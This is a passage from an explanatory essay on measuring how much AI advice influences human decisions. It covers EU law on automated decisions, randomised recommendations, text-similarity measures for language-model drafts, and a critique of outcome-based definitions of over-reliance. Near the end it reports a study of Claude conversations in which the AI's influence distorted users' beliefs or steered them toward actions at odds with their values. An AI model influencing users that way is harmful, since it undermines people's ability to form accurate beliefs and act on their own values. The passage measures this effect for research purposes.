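For some legal questions, a measure of influence is enough. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law restricts fully automated decisions, and in the SCHUFA case, about credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether the final decision on a loan had been decisively based on the automated one. Article 6(3) of the AI Act raises a similar question, because it exempts some systems from the high-risk rules if they are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. Laux and Ruschemeier observe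 that it is hard to prove a human decision was free of such influence. Randomising the recommendations addresses this difficulty by measuring the influence directly. If a loan officer approves 90% of applicants randomly given a favourable score and 10% of those given an unfavourable one, the score is determining most of the decisions, whether or not it is accurate.

### Open-ended text from language models

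All of this assumes the aid recommends one of a few options. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, explain why language models often don't fit this assumption. A model may give arguments for both options and recommend neither, and the user may accept its argument but reject its conclusion. The way it frames the problem can also influence the user gradually over a long conversation, with no single moment when the user accepts advice.

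One proposal is to measure how much of the model's output remains in the user's final text. One possible measure is edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length. Another is semantic similarity, a computer's estimate of how close two passages are in meaning. In long conversations, researchers would track these scores from turn to turn to see whether early suggestions shape later decisions.

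Edit distance is easy to calculate but can be misleading. If a manager changes "approve" to "reject" in a 500-word memo written by a model, the distance is 0.2%, which suggests near-total reliance even though the manager reversed the memo's conclusion. A manager who rewrites every sentence but keeps the conclusion appears independent. Semantic similarity handles the second case better but, like agreement, it can be high even when the model had no influence on the manager.

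Randomisation can correct for that too. Suppose the model drafts each memo in two versions that emphasise different considerations, and a coin flip decides which one the manager sees. The researcher compares the final memo with both versions. If its similarity is 0.70 to the version the manager saw and 0.55 to the other, the difference of 0.15 reflects the draft's influence, while the 0.55 includes whatever any memo on the subject would share. Some of the draft's influence will not appear as copying. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* allowed for this by analysing treatment decisions adjacent to the AI's advice separately from other decisions.

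Ibrahim and colleagues also want researchers to look at outcomes, such as whether users achieved their goal or protected their well-being, if necessary weeks later. They suggest calling it over-reliance when someone relies on the model and doesn't get the outcome they wanted. This definition has the same weakness as the pathology count, because a sensible decision that turned out badly counts as an error. It is also lopsided, because they count a failure without the model as under-reliance only if relying on it would have brought success, but count a failure with the model as over-reliance without asking whether the person would have succeeded alone. Someone who follows a model's good advice on a hopeless job application would count as over-reliant. Randomly giving some people access to the model would show how much access changes the success rate, even when nobody can say which advice was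 correct.

They also propose recording whether users click on sources and ask follow-up questions, and planting errors in controlled studies. Planted errors are useful even when most of a text has no right answer, because a memo on a question of judgement still contains dates, sums and quotations that can be wrong.

Researchers can also search records of real conversations. Anthropic looked for cases in which an AI's influence left users less able to form accurate beliefs, make their own value judgements or act on their values. Of more than 1.5 million conversations with Claude, one in 1,300 showed signs of distorted beliefs and one in 6,000 suggested actions at odds with the user's values, according to Tech Digest. Logs cover far more ordinary use than a trial can, but researchers can't tell from them what the same users would have believed or done without the AI, so the low rates are compatible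 with the 86% in the trial. For example, a search for distorted beliefs would not flag an analyst who adopts the agent's choice of yield per hectare without comment.
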